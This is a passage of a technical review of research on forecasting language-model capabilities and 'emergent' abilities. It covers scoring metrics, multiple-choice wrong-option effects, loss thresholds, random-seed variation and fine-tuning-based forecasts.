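Hu and colleagues made two forecasts. The simpler one uses the average pass rate over all questions. The other fits each question separately, because questions differ greatly in how fast models improve on them. As models grew from 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, the pass rate on one HumanEval programming problem rose from 0.4% to 80%, while on another it rose from zero to 0.8%. For questions the small models almost never solved, the researchers forecast the loss on the correct answer and converted it into a pass rate, using the relationship observed on easier questions.

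The table gives the results for the 2.4-billion-parameter model. Two of the tasks are from BIG-Bench: Date Understanding, which involves working out a date, and Emoji Movie, which involves naming a film from a row of emojis.

| Test | Training data | Actual pass rate | Forecast from averages | Forecast by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval | Code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
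| Date Understanding | Code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | Code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's abstract highlights the first forecast by question, which missed by 0.05% of the true value. The other three missed by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%, so the 0.05% was probably partly luck. The forecasts from averages missed by 9% to 21%.

The extrapolation was also short, since the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next one and used about 2.5 times the training compute. The last two rows are still impressive, because the forecasts came from smaller models, and even the largest model would probably have scored zero on an ordinary test with one attempt at each of about 50 questions.

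Using PassUntil, Hu and colleagues also found tasks that don't follow the formula. They tried eight BIG-Bench tasks with deliberately odd patterns, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, performance improved faster and faster relative to the straight line, which they call accelerated emergence. A line fitted to small models would therefore underestimate how well large ones do on such tasks, though each task had only 20 questions.

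Hu and colleagues prove that requiring several correct steps, a common explanation for jumps, can't produce acceleration if each step follows the formula at its own speed. The easy steps improve quickly at first, but the slowest one eventually limits the overall pass rate, so growth falls behind the line. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task and that a better one takes over as models grow, though they call their own test of this idea superficial.

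### Errors that cluster

Estimating accuracy on an L-token answer as p^L, where p is the per-token accuracy, assumes that token errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they aren't, but say the resulting curves still resemble the published jumps in accuracy.

Later studies of arithmetic errors indicate when the assumption is reasonable. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. In many of the errors, a column's digits added up to 9 or 10 and the model carried a one when it shouldn't have, or failed to carry when it should have. These errors were close to independent. If the chance of an error at each such column is e, the chance of getting n such columns right was roughly (1 − e)^n, though some models did better than this on the last such column.

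The other main type of error was misalignment, in which the model in effect shifted one of the numbers sideways before adding, which makes most of the answer's digits wrong. Carrying errors were the main type for Claude Opus 4.1, and misalignment was the main type for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so p^L fits some models better than others.

*Tokenization counts* (2024) reports errors that were even less random. With one way of splitting numbers into tokens, the model always got the fourth digit wrong when the sum had more digits than the numbers being added.

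If errors cluster on certain problems, the exact-match metric accounts for less of the jump in accuracy, which weakens the case against emergence. Suppose a model's probability p of getting each token right is 0.99 on half of the problems and 0.5 on the other half. Using the average p of 0.745 for every problem predicts 0.745^5, or 23%, accuracy on five-token answers. The true accuracy is the average of 95% and 3%, which is 49%. If every answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, exact-match accuracy equals the average p and rises just as gradually.

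The number of tokens in the answer, L, depends on the tokenizer. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes, so a six-digit answer has two tokens, and token edit distance counts a token with one wrong digit the same as a token with three. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found that about 80% of Llama 3 8B's errors in adding several numbers were in a single digit of the answer. That model represents each number below 1,000 as one token, so token edit distance would miss that the other digits were correct, and digit edit distance would be better.

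### When only the exact answer is useful

Other critics accept the mathematics but dispute its relevance. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants only 38. Partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Hu and colleagues agree that exact match is the measure people care about, and they add that a smoother metric can't explain why it rises suddenly. That last point goes too far, because if exact match is p^L, a gradual rise in p produces a steep rise in exact match.

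Miranda answered the objection about usefulness in an interview, AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024). Miranda argued that teachers give partial credit to a student who forgets to carry a one because one mistake doesn't mean the student can't do mathematics. The paper itself is more cautious, listing as a limitation that the best metric depends on human preferences and that the researchers knew of no study of whether people's judgements have sharp thresholds.

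Partial credit based on edit distance is a poor guide to how useful an answer is. If the right answer is 378 and each digit is a token, 376 and 978 both have an edit distance of 1, but only 376 would work as a rough estimate. Edit distance is better for tracking whether small models are improving.

The jump in exact match matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a model, whatever its cause. When per-token accuracy p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of five-token answers that are fully correct rises from 1 in 32 to more than half. The same reasoning applies to a harmful task that succeeds only if every step is right.

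### Smooth in hindsight

Schaeffer and colleagues drew their smooth curves after all the models existed. To rebut the claim that jumps are unpredictable, someone would have to forecast larger models' exact-match scores from small models alone. Wei wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that smoother metrics made this possible, and that his own group's loss curves had not helped them do it. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li said that Schaeffer and colleagues' paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump or when.

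If accuracy is exp(−L(c/N)^a), then log(−log(accuracy)) should fall in a straight line as log N increases, whatever the value of L. A line fitted to the published three-digit addition scores of the six GPT-3 models with up to 6.7 billion parameters predicts accuracies of 1.2% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 2.7% for the largest, but those models scored 8.4% and 80.4%.

Sampling error is too small to explain that gap. One possible reason is that the small models solved only a few unusually easy problems, or guessed some answers, so their average accuracy carried little information about the rest of the test. Hu and colleagues address this problem by fitting each question separately. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they used the power law only as an illustration and that their argument doesn't depend on it. But forecasting requires a specific formula, and knowing that a trend is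 smooth isn't enough to determine one.

All three of them later tested forecasts directly, together with Noam Levi. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used Pythia, a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models attempted 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. The researchers fitted the formula

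−log(pass rate) = E + A/C^α

where C is training compute and E, A and α are fitted constants. They then hid the results of the most expensive model, fitted the formula to cheaper ones and compared the forecast with the truth.

On GSM8K, with one attempt per problem, the forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. The typical error was then around 10% of −log(pass rate), so for a true pass rate of 2%, the forecast would fall between about 1.4% and 3.0%. The team also tried replacing compute with the probability that each model gave to a correct reference solution, a smoother measure of the kind Wei had asked about. On GSM8K, this made the fitted constants much more stable when the fit used only small models, but the forecasts were about as accurate as before.

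Results from a model close enough to the target would also have helped forecast GPT-3's accuracy on addition. A line through the results for the 6.7- and 13-billion-parameter models predicts scores of 82% on three-digit addition and 99.6% on two-digit addition for the largest model, which actually scored 80.4% and 100%. The same method predicts 5.5% on four-digit addition, where the 13-billion-parameter model solved only 8 of 2,000 problems, but the largest model scored 25.5%.

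## Multiple-choice tests: how accuracy loses the trend in the probabilities

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is also hard to forecast, even though these tests don't use exact match. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, trace much of the difficulty to the wrong answer choices. Accuracy depends on how the correct answer ranks against the few wrong choices offered. As a model grows, it can give the correct answer more probability and still get the question wrong, because the probability of a wrong choice rose even more.

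### One question at two model sizes

When testers score the text of the answer options, they start with the log-probability of the correct answer, which is the negative of the loss on that answer. Exponentiating it gives a probability that Schaeffer and colleagues describe as being over the whole vocabulary, because it is measured against everything else the model could have written. The testers then divide this probability by the total probability of the listed options to get the correct answer's share. The model is marked correct if no other option has a larger share.

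Suppose a small model gives the correct answer to a four-choice question a probability of 0.02, one tempting wrong answer 0.01 and the other two 0.005 each. A larger model gives the correct answer 0.04 and the tempting one 0.05, with the other two unchanged. The listed options total 0.04 for the small model and 0.10 for the larger one. Ignoring any correction for the length of the options, the scores are:

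| Measure | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct answer | −3.91 | −3.22 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Relative probability of the correct answer | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.344 | 0.615 |
| Mark | Right | Wrong |

The larger model is twice as good at predicting the correct answer, but it does worse on every measure that involves the other options.

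The Brier score in the table is the sum, over all the options, of the squared difference between the relative probability and its ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The small model gets (1 − 0.5)² + 0.25² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 0.344, and the larger one gets (1 − 0.4)² + 0.5² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.615. A perfect answer scores 0, an even spread over four options scores 0.75, and complete confidence in a wrong option scores 2. With two options, this score is twice the one described in the previous section, which counts the squared difference for the correct option only.

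If the tempting answer's probability had stayed at 0.01, the same doubling would have raised the correct answer's relative probability to 0.67 and lowered the Brier score to 0.15. Someone who knows only that the correct answer's probability rose from 0.02 to 0.04 can't tell which of these happened.

### Correlations with compute

To find out how often this matters, Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of publicly available models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question and each family, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the score on each measure in the table. A correlation of 1 means the score always rises with compute, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

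The families were Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360's Amber, all published in 2023 or 2024, and no model had more than 13 billion parameters. All were base models, trained only to predict text, with no further training to follow instructions. The researchers compared seven sizes of Cerebras-GPT. For OLMo, INCITE and Amber, they compared checkpoints, or copies saved during training, of a single 7-billion-parameter model in each family. They compared Pythia models both by size and by checkpoint. Much of the evidence therefore shows how scores change as one model trains for longer, which may differ from how they change with model size.

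On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions in every model family tested. Converting it to an ordinary probability changed nothing, because the measure was a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the listed options reduced the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, but switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again.

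Each correlation is computed from few points. INCITE has only six checkpoints, covering a fourfold range of compute, and with six points a rank correlation above 0.75 arises by chance about 5% of the time. Such chance correlations are too rare to explain a drop from 90% to 40%. The pattern also held when Schaeffer and colleagues summarized the correlations for each benchmark and model family in four ways. For each of three kinds of correlation, the measures came out in the expected order in at least 82% of cases.

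Accuracy loses more information because it depends only on which option has the largest relative probability. On a four-choice question, the model is always marked right if the correct answer's relative probability is above 0.5 and always marked wrong if it is below 0.25. In between, the result depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong options. The larger model in the table gives the correct answer 0.40 but is marked wrong because one wrong option has 0.50. It would have been marked right if the three wrong options had 0.20 each.

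Some of the drop at this last step comes from measuring correlation with a right-or-wrong score. The score takes only two values, so it can't correlate perfectly with compute even if the model switches cleanly from wrong to right. Over eight checkpoints, a question that a model gets wrong four times and then right four times has a rank correlation of 0.87. If only the last checkpoint gets it right, the correlation is 0.58, even though the switch is just as clean. The drop from 90% to 40% isn't affected, because the measures before and after it are both continuous.

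### The limits of the Brier score

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that the jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice results disappeared when they switched to the Brier score. The 2024 paper, which has the same lead author, concludes that continuous metrics such as the Brier score are not enough to make performance predictable.

The two results are compatible. The Brier score removes jumps caused by right-or-wrong marking, but it is calculated from the options' relative probabilities, and the wrong options have already weakened the relationship between those probabilities and compute. If a model multiplied the probability of every listed option by ten, its Brier score would stay the same, so the score can't be used to recover the correct answer's original probability. The Brier score can still help show whether right-or-wrong marking caused a particular jump, but it is much less useful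 for forecasting a large model's performance from small models alone.

### How the wrong options change with compute

A forecaster could try to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too. Schaeffer and colleagues found some support for this approach on several benchmarks, where the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tended to rise together as compute increased. However, for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the incorrect ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

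A plausible reason for the joint rise is that a model first learns what kind of answer fits. If a question asks for a planet, a slightly better model will give more probability to all the planets listed before it learns which one is right. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 text collections. They checked how well small models could predict which of two collections would give the higher accuracy at 1 billion parameters. For most small sizes, the total probability of all the options, right and wrong, predicted this about as well as the correct option's probability. They similarly suggest that the total may show how much a model has learned about the subject.

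On five of their ten benchmarks, these two measures gave better predictions from small models than accuracy or continuous measures that penalize probability on wrong options. The ranking tended to reverse once the small models had at least a tenth of the target's compute. Information about the wrong options therefore helped mainly when the models were already close to the target size, where forecasting is easiest.

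Schaeffer and colleagues proposed fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question, but left this to future work. The forecasts would have to be very precise. In the example above, the larger model's log-probabilities for the correct answer and the tempting wrong answer are −3.22 and −3.00. A forecast that misses each by 5%, in opposite directions, can reverse their order.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried a simpler way of including the wrong options. They wanted to forecast the accuracy of two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, from models with at most 1.3 billion. Their main method forecasts the average loss on the correct answers and then converts it into accuracy. In a variant, they replaced that loss with the negative logarithm of the correct answer's relative probability, averaged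 over all questions. For the question in the table, the ordinary loss falls from 3.91 to 3.22 as the model grows, but this relative loss rises from 0.69 to 0.92, matching the change in the mark.

Bhagia and colleagues estimated accuracy slightly better from the large models' actual relative loss than from their ordinary loss, with an average error of 2.75% against 3.6%. But a real forecast also has to predict the loss, and there the relative-loss variant did worse overall. For the 7-billion-parameter model, its average error over eight benchmarks was 5.1 percentage points, against 3.8 for the main method. On MMLU, the variant's error was 9.0 points and the main method's was 0.6. The variant did better on four of the eight benchmarks, but these were among the smaller ones, and Bhagia and colleagues give more weight to MMLU and HellaSwag, which have over 10,000 questions each.

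The relative loss barely changes between a poor model and a good one, so a small error in forecasting it becomes a large error in accuracy. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical knowledge, the relative loss falls only from 0.69 for guessing to 0.65 at 83% accuracy. For the 13-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge, a 4.7% error in the forecast loss became a 19.5% error in accuracy. This is evidence against forecasting accuracy from the relative loss, which is a single average, but it doesn't show whether separate trends for each answer option would work better.

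### Single questions and averages

Schaeffer and colleagues calculate their correlations for single questions, but forecasters usually want the score on a whole benchmark. The 2026 study *Item Response Scaling Laws*, for example, calculates the loss, the correct answer's probability and accuracy for each question, then averages each measure over the benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that changes in the wrong options' probabilities do not simply cancel out in such an average. Moving probability from one wrong option to another affects accuracy only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer, so the effects are lopsided.

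That argument shows that average accuracy can't be calculated from the average probability of the correct answer alone, but average accuracy could still follow a trend of its own. Suppose seven models of increasing size have chances of answering any question correctly that rise in equal steps from 40% to 60%, and each result is otherwise random. On a single question, the correlation between a model's score and its size rank would typically be only about 0.13. Over 1,000 questions, accuracy would rise by 20 points, with a standard error of 1.6 points for each model, so the trend would be obvious. Schaeffer and colleagues also did no backtesting, in which they would have hidden the larger models' results and tried to forecast them, so their correlations don't measure how large forecast errors would be.

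The error of 0.6 points on MMLU is a good reason to think that averages can be forecast without modelling the wrong options. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the conversion from loss to accuracy on small models with the same architecture and training data as the large ones. The fitted curve therefore already reflects how the wrong options usually behave, and the method should work as long as that behaviour carries over to larger models.

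It may not carry over when something else about the setup changes. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and tested them with and without retrieval, in which a program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval generally helped small models more when measured by the perplexity of the correct answer, but it helped large models more when measured by accuracy on all six multiple-choice benchmarks they compared. The Brier score agreed with accuracy on five of the six, so the reversal comes from including the wrong options in the calculation, not from scoring each answer as right or wrong. Averaging over whole benchmarks did not remove the disagreement.

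Singh and colleagues could still fit a formula to the error rate (the share of questions answered incorrectly) about as well as to perplexity, with an average prediction error of 6.3% for each on results left out of the fit. When they left out a model size entirely and predicted its results on the same six benchmarks, the average prediction error rose to about 17% for the error rate and 7% for perplexity, although one benchmark, SciQ, accounts for much of the difference between the two.

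The relative probabilities in newer models don't follow a simple pattern with size either. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) measures how evenly models spread probability over the options. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 concentrated it more than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 did on all four benchmarks tested. But in the Qwen 2.5 family, the 32-billion-parameter model concentrated it far more than the 7- or 72-billion-parameter model.

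Average performance can also look flat as models grow because gains on some questions offset declines on others. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) uses a modified Brier score to group BIG-Bench questions by how badly small models do on them. As models grow, performance on the hardest group gets worse and then better, while performance on the easiest group rises, dips and rises again.

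*Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) finds that, in models that answer questions about images, the probability of the correct option rises with compute on some hard questions and falls on others. On questions that a series of models got right less than 20% of the time, this probability was on average only 0.014 higher in the quarter of models with the most compute than in the quarter with the least. It rose by more than 0.05 in 32% of these cases and fell by more than 0.05 in 28%.

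## Jumps that remain under continuous scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attributed most sudden jumps to right-or-wrong scoring, and a score that changes gradually should turn those jumps into gentle slopes. But since 2024, several groups have scored language models with continuous metrics and still found long flat stretches that end in a rise. Others have found models of identical size that split into two groups, one that can do a task and one that can't.

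### A threshold in pretraining loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. This gave them roughly 200 data points, far more than Wei and colleagues had for any model family.

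The tests covered six kinds of task, each in English and Chinese. On four kinds, scores improved from the start as the loss fell: general-knowledge questions, choosing the most likely continuation of an event, reading comprehension, and working out what a pronoun refers to. On exam questions (MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval) and mathematical word problems (GSM8K and a Chinese translation of it), all three models stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, from 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on at most 500 billion tokens. These stayed close to chance on all four exam and word-problem tests.

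They rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. Both showed the same turning point. The Brier score also improved before the loss fell to 2.2, but it was still no better than 0.75, the score for giving four options equal probability.

A model that puts all its probability on option A for every four-option question is right a quarter of the time and has an average Brier score of 1.5, twice that of a model that spreads its probability evenly. Neither strategy uses the question, so a small model can halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident.

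Du and colleagues suspect that this explains why the jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice results disappeared when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo switched to the Brier score. They assume that the published scores were divided by the number of options, since one score would otherwise be implausibly low for the smallest model. On that assumption, giving every option equal probability scores 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.19 on the task with four and 0.16 on the task with five. Only the largest LaMDA model beats those values. The smaller models would then have improved smoothly by becoming better calibrated about answers they didn't know.

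Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in OpenLLaMA, a public family of models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, they scored MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, with a continuous metric based on probabilities, but performance still stayed flat and then turned upwards.

### Emergence defined by loss

Du and colleagues propose a new definition: an ability is emergent if it is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. If chance counts as zero, the score is

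score = 0 when L ≥ η, and f(L) when L < η

where L is the loss, η is the threshold and f rises as the loss falls. For a fixed amount of training text, the loss follows L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters and L∞, N₀ and α are constants. The score therefore leaves chance at

N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

This is the threshold in model size that Wei and colleagues observed, and it moves when the amount of text changes.

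The Chinchilla formula, with the constants from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, gives a rough idea of how much the model size at which an ability appears can vary with the amount of training text. Suppose an ability appears at a loss of 2.1. (This figure isn't comparable with Du and colleagues' 2.2, because the formula belongs to a different tokenizer and training set.) A model with 32 billion parameters would reach that loss after about 140 billion tokens, and one with 6 billion after about 860 billion. A model with fewer than about 2 billion parameters would never reach it, however much text it trained on.

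The evidence for a threshold has gaps. Scores climb gradually after the loss falls below 2.2, rather than jumping. With measurement noise, a smooth curve that starts out nearly flat, such as a logistic curve, could look the same. The rescoring does rule out right-or-wrong marking as the cause of the flat stretch on these two exams.

The case for a jump is weaker for word problems. Du and colleagues scored GSM8K only by exact match, which can hide small gains. In later experiments by Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, the tiny pass rates of Pythia models on GSM8K already followed a smooth formula.

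The threshold was also visible only after models had passed it, since the flat part of the curve didn't indicate that it would end at a loss of 2.2 rather than 2.0. The number doesn't apply to another developer's models, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text. Du and colleagues couldn't check the thresholds on the other two model families they examined, because the largest Pythia model is still at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta hasn't released LLaMA's intermediate checkpoints.

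### Models that differ only in their random seed

A number called the random seed determines the random values a model's parameters start with and the order of its training data. Large models are expensive to train, so developers usually train each size only once, and each point on most published scaling curves comes from a single seed.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers of several sizes, using 200 different random seeds for each size. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit addition, which they could solve only if they had learned a procedure that works at any length. To make the task feasible, the models wrote their answers backwards and the prompts labelled the digit positions. Each model answered 64,000 problems, so sampling error is negligible.

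At the smallest sizes, every model failed on the longer sums. At larger sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. Making the models wider or deeper gradually raised both the share that succeeded and the accuracy of those that did. The average over all 200 seeds therefore rose fairly evenly, but the most common result jumped at the size where the high-accuracy cluster became the larger of the two.

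An invented example shows what this does to an ordinary scaling curve. Suppose a failed model scores 5%, and that both the chance of success and the accuracy of successful models rise with size:

| Model size | Chance of success | Accuracy if successful | Average of many runs | One series of single runs | Another series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 23% | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 38% | 5% | 60% |
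| 3 | 80% | 70% | 57% | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 90% | 80% | 73% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 95% | 90% | 86% | 90% | 90% |

Suppose several labs each train one model per size, using the same data and settings. Each lab has a 16% chance of getting five successes, which form a straight line, and a 46% chance of seeing a single jump, at a size that depends on luck. There is a 38% chance that its curve rises and then falls back to 5% at some larger size.

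On a second task, counting from one number up to another, Zhao and colleagues trained 250 seeds per model size. From these runs, they could pick one series across sizes with an abrupt jump and another that was close to a straight line. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't remove the role of chance, because the number produces unrelated starting values in models of different sizes.

One change in these experiments was itself abrupt. The succeeding cluster appeared suddenly, already far from the failing one, once the addition models had three layers or two attention heads per layer. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to draw on.) Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for learning the procedure. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a lab that trained one model per size would probably have overestimated how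 big a model must be to learn it.

A forecaster would need two trends, one for the probability that a run succeeds and one for the accuracy of successful runs. Estimating the first takes many runs when success is rare. If 5% of runs succeed at some model size, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

### Two clusters under a continuous score

Exact match is a very strict way to score a 40-digit sum, so Zhao and colleagues checked whether it had created the two clusters. The clusters remained when they instead took the highest loss on any single token of each answer and averaged this over the test.

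This score is the highest loss on any token, which changes continuously as a model's probabilities change. If models of one size had differed only in degree, their scores should have formed a single spread-out group. The score could also be called harsh, since one badly predicted digit dominates it. Zhao and colleagues chose it because errors are rare, and averaging over all the digits would hide them. A gentler score might well bring the clusters closer together.

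The clusters also appear outside arithmetic. In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main one. In the test sentences, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the second rule gives a grammatical question. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70%, because they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most of the 80 seeds scored 100%, while some scored 0% because they had learned the first rule.

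All of these are small models trained on artificial data. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same effect in models trained on ordinary text. They used Pythia models at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten complete training runs from different seeds at each size. One task was to continue a string of characters that had already appeared once in the prompt. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, but all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied a lot between seeds.

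Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct next token, which is a continuous metric. It stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. To find the cause, they took the checkpoint just before the rise and replaced the attention patterns of 16 heads with those from the checkpoint just after it, leaving everything else unchanged. This recovered most of the gain, so the earlier checkpoint had apparently lacked little more than attention to the right earlier tokens.

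That experiment comes close to providing what Berti and colleagues asked for, a mechanism that explains the ability, but its evidence is narrow. Baherwani and colleagues mainly tested one prompt per task, because scores on different prompts for the same task turned upward at different times. A benchmark with thousands of questions would average over those times, so its overall score could rise smoothly. The tasks are also elementary, and no model had more than 410 million parameters.

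An abrupt change can still be predictable. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, and they tend to form within a short stretch of training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits a formula for when they appear:

updates = e^13.54 × B^−0.47 × C^−0.59

B is the batch size (the number of passages per training update) and C is the length of each passage in tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates before the heads appear by 28%, and doubling the passage length cuts it by about a third. The formula explains about 97% of the variation. Researchers fitted it to runs in which the heads had already appeared, so it helps estimate when a known change will happen but can't predict unknown ones.

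The effect of the random seed on large models and whole benchmarks is less clear. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with different seeds. Their average scores over a set of benchmarks were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but their scores on BLiMP, a test of grammar, varied more, with a spread of 1.6 points. At that size, the seed probably has little effect on averages over many tasks. Three runs are too few to rule out occasional failures on a single task, since a failure that affects one run in twenty would be absent from all three 86% of the time.

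### Learning to answer with a letter

To test a real benchmark without training hundreds of large models, Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained model with half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, replaced the weights in each copy's last attention layer and output layer with random values from a different seed, and trained each copy on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions.

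When practice questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to 0% on MMLU. At 10%, the copies split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or higher. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored roughly at chance or better. A larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, consistently reached that level at 10%.

The two clusters at 10% were still visible when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the answers. A statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution of these losses (p < 0.001). The copies' general training loss did have a single peak, so the split was specific to the benchmark. At 5%, the loss also showed clusters among the weak models that were not visible in their accuracy.

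A score near 0% on a four-choice test is much worse than guessing, and means that the model didn't produce a valid answer letter. The gap between the clusters, from 0% to about 25%, therefore mostly separates models that had learned the answer format from models that hadn't. Wei and colleagues described a different MMLU jump, from about 25% to 60% or more. Many testers avoid the gap between 0% and 25% by comparing only the probabilities of the four letters. The copies also shared nearly all their parameters and all their earlier training, so they varied much less than 80 independently trained models would. Their split is good evidence that learning a format can depend on luck, but weak evidence that acquiring knowledge does too.

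Format can also hold back a model that would otherwise score above chance. A model that knows the answer is "yellow" must still work out that yellow is option C. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) named this skill symbol binding, and treated a model as lacking it if reordering the options changed the model's answer. If testers look only at the letters, a model without the skill will score 25% however much it knows. That would explain why GPT-NeoX-20B did much worse on ARC-Challenge when scored on letters than on answer text.

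*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that requires almost no knowledge. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours with letters. Fully trained models all named the right colour when they could write it out. On the lettered version, the accuracy of Olmo 7B checkpoints rose from nearly random to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. Some of the checkpoints that passed this test still did badly on harder benchmarks, so the model learned the multiple-choice format before it learned the knowledge those benchmarks require.

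Other studies also found that the form of a question affects when an ability shows up. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked one model's knowledge of facts during training. The model became competent at completing sentences about the facts at 70,000 steps, at answering open questions at 85,000 and at answering multiple-choice questions at 99,000. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) found that checkpoints of OLMo 7B did better on analogies earlier in training when they chose from given answers than when they had to produce one.

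Format probably doesn't explain all of Du and colleagues' results. Like MMLU, their English reading test, RACE, consists of multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt, yet RACE scores rose from the start. The models should therefore have been able to handle the format on MMLU too. GSM8K has no answer letters, but its scores began to rise at the same loss as MMLU's. Du and colleagues attribute the late rise on four of their tests to those tests being harder.

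### Forecasting the threshold by fine-tuning

If small models fail partly because they haven't learned what a test requires, some training on similar questions should bring out their abilities. Newer models have often seen more material that resembles MMLU and GSM8K, so *Training on the Test Task* (2024) gives 53 models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, the same fine-tuning on such material before evaluating them. Their scores then follow a much cleaner trend in the logarithm of compute, and results from much smaller models become useful for predicting those of larger ones.

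Snell and colleagues turned the idea into a forecasting method. Their question was at what pretraining loss a model will start to beat chance with only a few worked examples in its prompt, given access only to models that don't. They describe performance as a flat line with a bend:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, A is the slope after the bend, and E is the loss at which the bend occurs. When they fine-tuned the models on a task, the bend moved to a higher loss, so weaker models began to beat chance. More fine-tuning examples moved it further. They modelled this shift as

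E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. After fitting the curve to models fine-tuned on various amounts of data, they extended it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The value of E there is the forecast.

Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA. No checkpoint of the 3-billion-parameter model scored meaningfully above chance on any of four benchmarks, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models did before their training ended. Using only the smallest model, they located the bend to within 0.1 on the loss scale for all four. They then discarded the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, the method worked with 4.3 times less compute than the first model above chance had used. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, and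 only 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

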